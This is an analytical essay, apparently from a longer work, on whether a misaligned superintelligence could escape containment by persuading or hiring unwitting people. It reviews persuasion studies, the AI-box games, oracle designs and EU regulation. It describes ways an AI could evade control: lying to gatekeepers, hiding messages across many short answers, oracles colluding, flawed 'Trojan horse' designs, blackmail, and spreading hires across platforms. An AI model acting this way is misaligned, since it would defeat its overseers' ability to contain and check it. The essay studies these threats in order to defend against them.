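The programmer Maciej Ceglowski doubts that intelligence gives anyone power over creatures that refuse to cooperate. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, published on Idle Words, he points out that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. Einstein could have forced the cat in by hand, but it would have fought him. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat emus, which scattered.

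The argument assumes the AI has to move a particular creature that doesn't want to move. It also assumes a large gap in intelligence might stop the AI from understanding how people think, just as we fail to think like cats.

The best reply is that Hawking could have asked an assistant to put the cat in the carrier. People can follow instructions, accept a fee and believe a false story, and a plan needs only willing people, such as the machinist, who wants the work. Current AI systems have also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and some already imitate people well enough to fool them. The cat comparison works better when a plan depends on one person who has decided to refuse, and the emu comparison works better when a plan requires control over a whole population.

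Ceglowski also argues that technical ability belongs to a civilisation more than to a single mind. If Intel's best chip designers were alone on a desert island, he says, they would need centuries to start making microchips. An AI with an internet connection could order what it needed, but each order would bring another person into the plan.

His talk also offers a useful defence. He describes himself as very easy to persuade, and recommends judging a strange argument partly by who is making it and in what circumstances. Someone who knows that a machine can out-argue her could decide in advance not to act on its arguments, however good they seem. That would make her as stubborn as the cat, but she would also reject some good advice.

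### How persuasion has grown with model size

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a study in the journal Science. Models trained with ten times as much computation had a persuasive effect about 1.6 points larger on a 100-point scale. If that trend continued, a millionfold increase in computation would add about 9.5 points, roughly doubling the average effect in the study.

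The trend may not hold even that far. Size made no reliable difference among models that AI companies had trained further with their own methods. Two versions of GPT-4o that appear to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation.

How the researchers used a model mattered more than its size:

- Telling the model to give facts and evidence added 2.3 points, compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as it could.
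- A second AI that picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies also added 2.3 points to freely available models. With its help, a small model was at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.
- Tailoring the conversation to the person added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1.

The last result is a poor test of what a superintelligence could do with private information. The models were given at most a person's opinion, a short explanation of it, and nine facts such as age and political party, which did not include whether the person was in debt.

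Newer models do seem more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) did not find enough evidence of an overall difference between AI and human persuaders, but within months AI was beating champion debaters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that the newest models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, which older models had only matched. Larger models also did better in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), although they were persuading another AI.

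The advantage AI gained over the debaters by supplying more information may be close to its limit. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's replies in a typical conversation would take over seven minutes to read at 240 words a minute, about half the time the conversation lasted. A superintelligence could write a thousand times as much, but nobody could read it all. It would have to choose better facts instead, and we don't know how much difference that would make.

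### Why hiring and fraud may differ

Even a firm limit on how much AI can change people's political views would not prove that there is a limit on how well it can recruit them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) counted how many people signed real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, talking with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

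The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, practically zero. Supplying information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures.

The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support a petition, but it got signatures mainly from people who did. Getting supporters to sign is closer to how an employer or a fraudster gets people to act. An AI that needs a part made can look for a machinist who is short of work, without having to change his mind.

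A message can also have almost no average effect and still persuade the few people needed for a plan. If a message gets one person in 10,000 to post a parcel, a survey of 2,000 people would probably find no effect. An AI that sent the message to a million people would have about 100 helpers.

Fraud often depends on trust that builds over many conversations. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners without knowing that one was an AI. They trusted the AI more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human. The sample is too small to show how large the advantage is, but the study tests a kind of influence that 15-minute political experiments can't measure.

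There could still be a separate limit on how well an AI can recruit people. The best and worst petition strategies differed by only 7.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty may be getting people to engage with an AI in the first place, and they paid their participants to do so.

### Planning far ahead

A long covert plan also has to survive events that nobody can foresee. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that extra intelligence is of limited use for this. They accept that an AI might far surpass people in many fields and pursue goals over years. But they argue that in a chaotic world small errors grow, as they do in weather forecasting, until even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They therefore expect superhuman intelligence to be more of an advantage in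 engineering than in running a company.

They support this with scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while the heads of large companies scored only about 0.85 above. They would expect company heads to score in the top 0.1% if running a company mainly rewarded the ability to process information.

The Swedish figures are weak evidence. Companies may choose leaders for their confidence or connections, and differences among people are a poor guide to a mind far outside the human range. The argument about chaos is stronger, but it applies much more to slow plans, such as building Karnofsky's headquarters, than to quick ones, such as Yudkowsky's errand, which takes about a week.

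One reader correctly replied to Barak and Edelman that an AI needs to find only one long plan that works. The AI also doesn't have to foresee everything, because it can take one step, see what happens and adjust. But adjusting requires information from the outside world, and to get it the AI may have to ask a helper more questions or place another order.

Forecasting tests offer a rough check on whether there is a ceiling. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute projected that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026. By July it reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that this had probably already happened. The forecasting company Good Judgment objects in *Not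 So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that professionals still led individual bots on a different leaderboard.

Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, compared 527 ForecastBench forecasters with the market prices ForecastBench had shown them. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it by more than luck could explain. This fits a ceiling on prediction, but none of the forecasters was superintelligent, and a market price already combines what many people know. Predicting an election is also harder than predicting whether a machinist who has accepted every order this year will accept another.

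### Slow institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), and again in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that many of the limits lie outside the AI. An AI affects the world only when people deploy it, and products, working habits, organisations and laws each take time to change. The AI can't remove these limits by improving its own design.

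They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI matched superforecasters, that would not refute the first prediction, but it would make it less likely to hold. AI has outperformed professional canvassers at raising donations, but people were giving a few pence to a children's charity, which is hardly against their interests.

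AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and will become so capable that judgements about what it can't do no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that improving an AI system's design would not remove obstacles outside the system. They seem right about a factory permit, because the wait depends on the officials.

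A hidden plan, however, could use institutions as they already are. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They are referring to people who misuse AI, but the same applies to an AI that posts a job on RentAHuman. Institutions that change slowly may also be slow to defend themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan note that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology.

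### Defenders with AI of their own

People looking for a hidden plan would have AI systems too. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that programs that search software for security flaws have far outperformed people for years and are free for anyone to use, including criminals. These programs became important defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access than attackers to the systems they are testing. A company could similarly let an AI read all its orders, payments and messages.

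Such a system might even catch the AI that chooses suppliers for the shipping clerk. Suppose the AI should split orders evenly between two equally good suppliers but sends 55% to one of them. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor would need about 780 orders to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A program could do that count every night, though a person might never do it. But the program could only detect the bias if it tested for that particular preference. If it tested 1,000 possible preferences this way, about 50 would look suspicious even if the AI were honest.

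Barak and Edelman expect people to rely on AIs with short-term goals, which would do one limited job and have no reason to join a longer plot. They add that checking an answer is generally easier than finding it. But they concede that training meant to produce only short-term goals could accidentally produce long-term ones. Companies also now sell agents that work on a problem for days.

The defenders' systems may also be weaker, because a laboratory's most capable AI could be the one it suspects. A weaker AI could check whether an order matches an approved project, but it might not understand what a new machine is for. Kapoor and Narayanan think that rivals can match the most advanced AI within months, so a superintelligence might soon have an equal, but Yudkowsky's errand would be over by then. Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that schools, hospitals and small businesses are poorly defended,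 and the machinist's workshop probably has no AI auditor.

A laboratory could use a copy of the suspected AI to check it, but the copy might share its goals or its blind spots. Two checkers that each miss one bad plan in ten will both miss only one in a hundred if their errors are independent, but still one in ten if they have exactly the same faults. A system from another company would probably share fewer faults, but the laboratory would have to let a competitor's AI read its records.

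## What this means for keeping an AI in a box

A laboratory that doubts it could spot a hidden plan in time might prefer to make one impossible by keeping the AI in a box. According to premise 5, a box isn't enough if it leaves a human channel open. The best-known evidence for this comes from a series of games, but they test only one of the ways a person could let a plan through.

### The AI-box games

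People kept telling Yudkowsky that an AI could never talk them into releasing it, because they could always say no. He offered to test this in a private text chat of at least two hours, with himself as the AI and one of them as the gatekeeper. If he was still in the box at the end, he would pay the gatekeeper $10. Nathan Russell accepted in March 2002 and David McFadzean accepted in July, when the offer was $20, and both let him out.

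Apart from the minimum time and a promise of secrecy, those two games had no agreed rules. Yudkowsky wrote some afterwards:

- The AI player may lie and manipulate, but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world.
- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may ignore every argument and even drop out of character.
- The gatekeeper decides alone, without consulting friends or a committee.
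- The AI player decides the result of any test, so the gatekeeper can't announce that the AI's cancer cure killed the patients.
- Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

The gatekeeper also has to release the AI knowingly and by choice. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count, and neither does getting them to accept a blueprint for a machine that a real AI could obviously use to escape. The AI player could hand over a design for a water filter with a hidden flaw, see the gatekeeper send it to a factory, and still lose.

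The games therefore test persuasion, not whether an AI could get help from someone who doesn't know what she is helping with. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which the AI player could also win with a "Trojan Horse gift", with a third person as judge. But even this couldn't show whether a laboratory's engineers would find the flaw in a real filter, because the players have no real design to inspect and the AI player makes up the test results.

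In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky explains that he played three more games after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he was losing. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* gives his record as three releases in five attempts and mentions only a $10 reward, although four of the five games had other stakes. With so few games, his true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Perhaps high stakes make gatekeepers firmer, but three games against people with serious money to lose are too few to establish that.

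Other players have had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports winning once as the AI in 2013, after an earlier defeat, and once as the gatekeeper. Tuxedage then played two more games as the AI against the highest bidders, to find out whether the win was skill or luck, and lost both. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a software engineer describes giving in to a housemate after about four hours, with no money at stake. Several readers replied that they had won easily as gatekeepers. One suspected that people rarely report wins they expected, which would make AI players look more successful in published games than they usually are.

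The secrecy rule makes all of this hard to check. Yudkowsky introduced it so that nobody could read a log and say that the winning argument wouldn't have worked on them. But it also hides whether a gatekeeper gave in to a good argument, took a bribe, or let the AI out so that people would take AI risk more seriously. Tuxedage's win is a partial exception, because another forum member read the log and confirmed that both players had followed the rules. The gatekeeper in that game later stopped defending the decision and described it as a phase, but a change of mind would do little good once a real AI had been let out.

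Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". If the reports are honest, they show that someone who has firmly decided to refuse can still be persuaded to give in, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a real gatekeeper would fail. The game was too easy for the AI because the gatekeepers knew that nothing terrible would happen if they gave in, but too hard because the AI player was an ordinary human with a few hours to talk.

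A real laboratory could also use defences that the rules forbid. It could require two people's consent, make the operator wait a week, or give her no way to release the system. These defences are easy to adopt and would probably work well against an AI's pleas to be released.

### Refusing release and still helping

If the gatekeeper never gives in, the AI is still an oracle that answers the operator's questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses this arrangement and concludes that even such a narrow system presents considerable challenges.

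The main risk from a boxed AI is harmful advice. Its answers are useful only if someone acts on them, so an operator who would never release the AI can still help carry out its plan without knowing it. If a laboratory built the AI to design filters, for example, the operator would be suspicious if it asked to be released, but she would expect to send its designs to a factory.

The philosopher David Chalmers, who thought a leakproof box was impossible or at least pointless, also warned about information leaking in. He advised telling the AI as little as possible, because an AI that knew nothing about people would find it harder to manipulate them. This would weaken premise 2, that the system can get people to act. But *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that it probably wouldn't help much against a superintelligence, because people can't tell how much they give away. If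 the operator asks why a factory's medicine keeps spoiling, the AI can infer that people fall ill, that they run factories and that they couldn't solve the problem themselves. An AI that had never read about people would also be of little use in medicine or law.

Researchers have proposed several more specific ways to use an oracle without falling for a harmful answer. These proposals generally assume that the box itself is secure, although in 2026 containment also failed without anyone helping the AI.

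### Choosing from a fixed list

The laboratory could let the AI choose only from answers that people wrote in advance. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call such an AI a low-bandwidth oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. This restriction also targets premise 2, because the AI can't ask anyone to post a parcel if no answer on the list mentions one.

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Ten such choices can pick out one of 1,024 possibilities (2^10), so an answer chosen from 1,000 options carries about 10 bits, enough to spell about two letters. A detailed drawing of a metal part would probably take thousands of answers, and the operator would have to know to read them as a code.

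The drawback is that the AI can't suggest anything its users haven't already thought of. It could pick the most promising of 1,000 research projects, but it couldn't invent a better one. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the AI's choice alongside a random project from the list, and rewarding the AI according to how much better its choice turns out. That is a sensible way to judge an answer nobody could check immediately, but the laboratory would have to pay for two projects and might wait years for the result.

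A short answer can also do great harm. "Is this filter safe?" needs only a yes or a no, and a false yes could poison a city. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. But that length depends on the question, and for some questions it is one bit. The list of allowed answers protects people only if every answer on it would be harmless even when wrong.

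Answers that are harmless individually could also become dangerous in combination. An AI that chooses each answer from a list of 1,000 could encode a message of about 200 letters in a hundred answers. To discourage an AI from spreading a message over many answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke would reward each answer separately, so that the AI gains nothing from what happens later.

They also warn against getting around the limit with a second AI. Suppose a laboratory trusts no message longer than 5 bits but needs a 10-bit answer, so it asks two oracles for half each. If it can't check the first half before it receives the second, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. The oracles wouldn't need to communicate, because both would gain if the message got them released.

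### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Even an oracle, an AI that only makes predictions, can influence events through the people who read them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that an oracle rewarded for being right may phrase its answer to make it come true. For example, if investors trust the AI, its prediction that a share will rise can come true because they read it and buy the share.

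Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle avoids this by earning rewards only when nobody reads its answer. At random, and rarely, the laboratory's equipment hides an answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic system then waits for the real outcome and scores the answer. In all other cases the AI shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it wrote. Its reward is:

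I × S(F, o)

I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true figure, and o is the AI's answer. S is a scoring rule that gives an honest estimate the best average score. One example is −(F − o)², which penalises the AI by the square of its error.

If the laboratory erases 1% of answers, the AI's expected reward is 1% of the score it expects if nobody reads the answer. What readers might do doesn't affect this number, because the AI gets zero whenever anyone reads its answer. An answer that persuaded readers to open the box would therefore earn nothing.

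Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would otherwise have made 6, an ordinary oracle could predict 10.5 and be exactly right, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle, a small neural network, learned to predict 6, and the company then made 7.8. The design gives up some accuracy when people read the prediction so that the AI has no reason to influence them.

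This weakens premise 2 by removing the AI's motive to persuade people, and leaves its ability to do so unchanged. But people can ask only about things a machine can measure later. To ask whether a medical treatment works, they would have to carry out the treatment even when the answer had been erased before they saw it. The AI also learns only from erased answers, so if 1% are erased, it would need 100,000 questions to learn from 1,000 answers. And if an answer is erased, the laboratory mustn't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might expect this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which erasures happen only in the imaginary world that the AI uses for planning, so people could read every answer.

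A more serious weakness is that the design only works if the AI cares about its reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the worst possible assumption about the AI's intelligence, but still assume it tries to get as much reward as it can. Training doesn't guarantee that, as the agent that ignored the moved coin showed. An AI that wanted a metal part for some other reason could use the 99% of answers that people read to get it, and accept a poor score on the rest. Containment is supposed to work whatever the AI's goals are, and the counterfactual oracle doesn't meet that standard.

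### Locking the operator in with the AI

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, try to remove the motive another way, by sealing the operator in a room with the computer. She reads the AI's text on a screen, types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. The AI values only the rewards of the current session. If she presses the button that opens the door, the session ends before the door opens, and the AI gets zero for every remaining step.

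A plan that requires the operator to post a letter could therefore produce results only after the AI's rewards for the session were final. Like the counterfactual oracle, this design weakens premise 2 by shaping the AI's motives. The human channel remains, because the operator leaves at the end knowing what she has read. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), which describes the same design, acknowledges this limited connection between the room and the outside world.

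Cohen and colleagues noticed that the AI might still want to influence events outside if it came to treat its reward as the number stored in the computer's memory, rather than the number the operator typed. It might then trick her into doing something after she left that would lead to somebody changing the stored number.

Some researchers propose making the AI prefer explanations that need less memory to predict what happens during a session. They assume that an accurate model of the room and the outside world needs more memory than a model of the room alone. If so, they prove that a strong enough preference makes it arbitrarily close to certain that the AI will eventually have no reason to influence the outside world.

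"Eventually" could be a long time, and the proof sets no limit on it. For the early sessions, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that they expect the AI to learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the world to make elaborate plans. That sounds plausible for an AI that starts out ignorant, but less so for one that has already read much of the internet. The algorithm is also impossible to run in practice because it would have to simulate the entire world, along with many alternatives.

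The arrangement also makes the AI much less useful. The operator has to reward an answer before anyone can try it outside, so she can't build the filter or phone a chemist first. The AI therefore has a reason to be convincing, but it has a reason to be correct only where she can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues think this kind of deception wouldn't be dangerous, because the AI has no use for power outside the room. If an answer turned out to be faulty, better-informed operators could go back and ask for the strongest argument against the next proposal. This seems a good way to improve a scientific theory, but it is less reassuring for the filter, which could poison people before anyone found the fault, even if the AI intended no harm.

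Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. The AI might demand high rewards and threaten to cause harm outside the box. It could carry out the threat only by making the operator its agent, "knowingly or unknowingly", so they reply that she could defeat it by doing nothing once she left. But she wouldn't know which of her actions the threat depended on, and the laboratory would have no reason to run the AI if it did nothing with the answers.

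### Asking only for answers people can check

The laboratory could also refuse to act on any answer it can't verify. This targets premise 4, that nobody works out the purpose in time, because someone checks each answer for flaws before anyone acts on it.

Mathematics suits this approach well. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) proposes narrow oracles that only carry out mathematical computations. A fairly simple program can check each step of even a long, strange proof, so people don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. But the program itself has to be sound, and the paper warns that a larger AI might exploit weaknesses in such tools to manipulate the person using them.

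A checked proof shows that a theorem is true, but not why the AI offered it or what someone might build with it. Most answers people would want from a superintelligence also can't be checked this way. A new medicine takes years to test, and a five-year trial can't rule out harm that appears after twenty. The laboratory could limit itself to questions whose answers can be checked quickly, but it would give up much of what it built the AI for.

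*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests a less laborious method for questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time. The AI answers them all, then the laboratory picks a thousand answers at random and tests those thoroughly. Because the laboratory picks them afterwards, the AI can't behave well only on the answers that will be checked. According to the paper, this would give a pretty good estimate of the AI's trustworthiness, however many questions people asked.

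Testing a thousand of the AI's answers at random would give a good estimate of how often it lies, but a hidden plan may need only one lie. If 1% of the answers were false, the tests would almost certainly find some. But if the AI gave 100,000 answers and only one was false, there would be a 1% chance that the sample included it. A laboratory would do better to check every answer that lives depend on and test the rest at random.

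The paper also proposes asking the same question of several different oracles that can't communicate with each other. A lie would then work only if they all told the same one. This could help when a question has many possible wrong answers. But a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two dishonest oracles could easily agree by accident.

### What the undecidability proof shows

The title of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021) suggests that all of these efforts are hopeless. The paper's central result concerns an imaginary checker that takes any program and its input data and always correctly determines whether running the program will harm people.

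Alfonseca and colleagues prove that nobody can build this checker. They start from the halting problem, which is to work out whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing showed that no single method can do this for every program. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Take any program, and write a second one that runs the first and then harms people if the first one stops.
2. Ask the checker whether the second program is harmful. It is harmful exactly when the first program stops.
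3. The checker's answer would therefore solve the halting problem for every program, which is impossible. So the checker can't exist.

The proof is sound, but it applies only to a method that must work for every possible program. A laboratory only has to contain the system it has built, and many programs are easy to judge, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. The laboratory could also use a cautious checker that blocks everything it can't prove harmless. This checker wouldn't let a harmful program through, but it would also block many harmless ones, so it wouldn't meet Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment, which requires letting every harmless program run.

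A problem that no general method can solve may still be solvable in particular cases, as one of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples shows. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general method can identify one for every size. Alfonseca and colleagues noted that about 40 programs of one very small size were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled that size with a computer-checked proof.

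The example also supports a more modest version of Alfonseca and colleagues' argument. Programs only slightly larger are already extremely hard to analyse, and a superintelligence would be enormously larger. They point out that engineers can verify only restricted kinds of program, such as those used for scheduling trains, and that an AI meant to help with epidemics or poverty wouldn't be one of them. They are probably right that nobody will soon be able to prove how such an AI will behave, but unlike the theorem, this is a practical limit that could change.

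A box also works without anyone predicting what the program inside will do. The proof itself relies on this when it assumes that the first program can't hurt anyone while it runs, because it is "isolated from the external world". A computer in a locked room with no screen is isolated in the same way, whatever it is computing.

The theorem therefore gives premise 5 little support. It treats harm as a command that the program carries out itself, and the proof doesn't include a human operator. Whether an operator acts on a dangerous answer depends on what she knows, who else checks it and how rushed she is.

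### The pressure to open the box

In the AI-box games, the gatekeeper only has to refuse to let the AI out, but a company that has spent billions on an AI needs people to use it, and every remedy above makes the AI slower or less useful. One reader of *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* expected a company to connect a dangerous AI to the internet, and then to email, calendars and household devices, because the company would have no other way to pay for its research. The gatekeeper from that game pointed out that OpenAI and Google had given their systems internet access within months of launching them.

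The disadvantage of confining an AI also grows as the AI gets better. Suppose an AI can design a new filter in a minute, but the laboratory needs a day to check each design. A competitor that skips the checks could get 1,440 designs in that time. Some would be bad, but customers might not find out until much later. If a new model were ten times faster, the careful laboratory would still get one design a day, while its competitor would get 14,400.

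Under this pressure, a company might release a misaligned AI even if the AI never argued for its release. The AI would only have to give good answers until the managers decided the box was costing them too much. Premise 5 would then hardly matter, because the AI could begin its hidden plan after its release, using an email account and a payment card.

Another reader of the post argued that the games are still relevant, because people at AI companies read a model's output and decide whether it is ready for the public. The reader suspected that many of them are too confident that nobody could talk them into a bad decision. These employees are better placed than the gatekeepers in the games, because they have colleagues, tests and more than two hours to decide. But they also have a launch date, and their employer usually wants them to approve the model.

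Commercial pressure can also favor containment. A bank or hospital may pay extra for a system that has no connection to the internet, and a company that released a dangerous AI could lose its customers. But the company would bear only part of the harm, unless the law made it pay for the rest. It might also decide, after a competitor's release, that waiting no longer protected anyone.

A laboratory would also probably relax the AI's containment gradually. It might lengthen the list of permitted answers because users find it frustrating, then test 100 answers in each batch instead of 1,000, and then let the operator keep her phone in the room to look things up. Each change would have a sensible reason, and the laboratory could make all of them without ever formally considering whether to release the AI.

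## Safeguards outside the box: employers, platforms, law and the people hired

Even if a laboratory relaxes its AI's confinement one sensible step at a time, people outside the laboratory can still obstruct the AI's plans. The machinist can ask questions, the website that advertised the job can check who posted it, and the bank can hold the payment. These safeguards matter most for AI systems that were never confined. They mainly weaken premise 4, that nobody works out the purpose in time, by making helpers more suspicious or traces easier to see.

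### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply AI systems in the European Union to design them so that people know when they are dealing with a machine. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says people must learn this by the start of the first interaction, unless it is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Luna, the shop manager in San Francisco that told job applicants it was an AI only if they asked, would not meet this standard.

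In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave companies more time to comply with some parts of the Act, but it did not change the August date for this duty.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | An AI must tell people that it is an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | AI systems that were on the market before August must put machine-readable marks on the text, images, sound and video they generate |
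| 2 December 2027 | Stricter rules for a list of "high-risk" uses |
| 2 August 2028 | The same stricter rules for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover |

According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the high-risk uses include placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. An AI that interviews baristas by phone, as Mona did in Stockholm, must therefore disclose now that it is an AI, but the stricter rules on how it selects them will not apply for another year.

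For exposing a hidden plan, knowing whom an AI is working for matters more than knowing that it is an AI. The European Commission (2026), in guidelines published in July, wants AI agents to disclose both. If the company that makes an agent can't predict whether it will interact with people, the agent should identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. A machinist who has been told whom the agent is acting for can phone that person to check an order. If that person has never heard of it, the machinist has something much more serious to report than an odd drawing.

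A court might not uphold this duty in full. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, pointed out that a draft of the guidelines went further than the Act on agents. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

The rules also do little in the locked-room case, because they cover only direct contact between an AI and a person. If the operator forwards the AI's drawing under her own name, nobody has to tell the machinist that an AI made it. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A superintelligence would probably spend its first months in a laboratory, under this exemption.

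A misaligned AI could also leave the label off. The Commission suggests that agents could prove their identity and authorisations with electronic certificates, kept in the digital wallets the EU is introducing. If every honest agent carried a certificate, the machinist could turn away any agent that didn't. But the AI could pose as a human customer, so the certificates would protect him only if human customers had to identify themselves too.

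Labels cost little, but people stop noticing them, which the Commission calls "banner blindness". If the machinist gets twenty honest orders a week from AI agents, he won't worry about the label on the twenty-first. Disclosure would help far more if the AI was supposed to be sealed in a room.

### Checking who is paying and what they buy

EU law already requires labour platforms to report data, but mostly about their workers. The Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, makes platforms tell the authorities how many workers they have and what hours those workers work and what they earn, according to Lexgo, a legal news site. These figures wouldn't show whether one customer had ordered forty unusual errands.

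A platform could require customers to prove who they are and pay from an account in the same name. These checks would connect jobs that look unrelated, so an outsider could notice the pattern, though they wouldn't reveal what any job was for. RentAHuman's records in February would have been little use for this, because they listed nearly every customer as human.

Krook notes that an AI agent needs someone's card or login to hire anybody, but says the agent's user could stay hidden, for example behind a shell company or by running a freely available model that requires no account. Identity checks would make hiding harder, but they would fail if a person lent the AI their name, as money mules lend their bank accounts.

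Identity checks would fail if the agent used its own user's account, because the name, card and bank would all be genuine. The user might be the only person who could notice something wrong, and only if she saw more than a monthly total of the agent's spending. The agent's maker could send her a list of everyone the agent had hired, what each of them did and where they sent the result. The list would cost little to produce, but she might not read it.

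Checks on customers take time, collect private information and shut out people without the right documents. A platform that requires these checks may also lose business to one that doesn't. Checking each listing takes less work, but the simple screening rules that worked on RentAHuman's crude scams would have let through a polite request for a metal part.

The directive also limits how closely a platform can watch its workers. According to the National Law Review, platforms may not use AI tools to process workers' private conversations, or to identify a worker by comparing biometric data, such as a face scan, with a database of many people. This means a platform can't search its workers' private chats for signs of a plot. The ban is probably still worthwhile, because workers who expect their employer to read their messages are less likely to tell each other about a strange job.

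Sellers of dangerous goods can check a purchase even if the buyer suspects nothing. A 2019 EU regulation requires businesses that sell certain chemicals that could be used to make explosives to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. One warning sign is a buyer who can't plausibly explain what the product is for. An unwitting participant could easily fail this test, because the AI would have to supply his explanation and the seller might know far more about the subject than he does.

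Splitting a plan into small tasks doesn't get around such a check. In one of Krook's examples, an AI preparing an attack divides the work into five errands that are each legal, such as renting storage space and buying tickets to a sports event. But if the plan requires a product whose sales sellers monitor, someone still has to buy it. The AI could spread the purchase among several people, which would give several sellers a chance to notice.

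These checks delay farmers, schools and small laboratories with honest reasons to buy the same things. They also do nothing about a plan that uses only ordinary materials. No regulator would list the machinist's part, for example, because it would also fit a water pump.

### What the job is for, and who else has one like it

The customer in Porto gave no reason for the walk, so there was no claim for anyone to disprove. A legal right to know what a task is for would require an AI with a hidden plan to state a purpose. If it lied, the worker, the platform or the police could later prove it.

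The Platform Work Directive's information rights only cover the software that manages workers, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) explains. Workers can find out about automated systems, ask a person to review important decisions and contest decisions that affect their working conditions. A courier could use these rights to learn why an app stopped giving her work, but not why a customer wanted a parcel moved.

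A right to know a job's purpose would burden honest employers who want secrecy, such as a company testing an unreleased product or someone planning a surprise party. The law could let them give their reason to the platform, which would pass it on only if the worker or the police raised a concern. It could also limit the right to riskier jobs, such as collecting a sealed package.

Even a full right would only give workers a statement that most of them couldn't check. The machinist would get the same "water pump" explanation on a form instead of in an email. The right wouldn't help the shipping clerk either, because her company really does want the goods she orders.

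Workers might learn more from each other. Article 20 of the directive requires platforms to let them "contact and communicate privately and securely with each other", as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing Article 20 of the EU Platform Work Directive*. The rule was written with pay and conditions in mind, but the same channel would let ten people with odd errands discover that they had the same customer. This makes it more likely that people who don't know a plan's purpose will grow suspicious and report something. An AI could get around this by hiring each person through a different platform.

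Few of the workers have this right yet. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed the required laws by the day before the deadline. Only four of the 27 EU countries met the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026).

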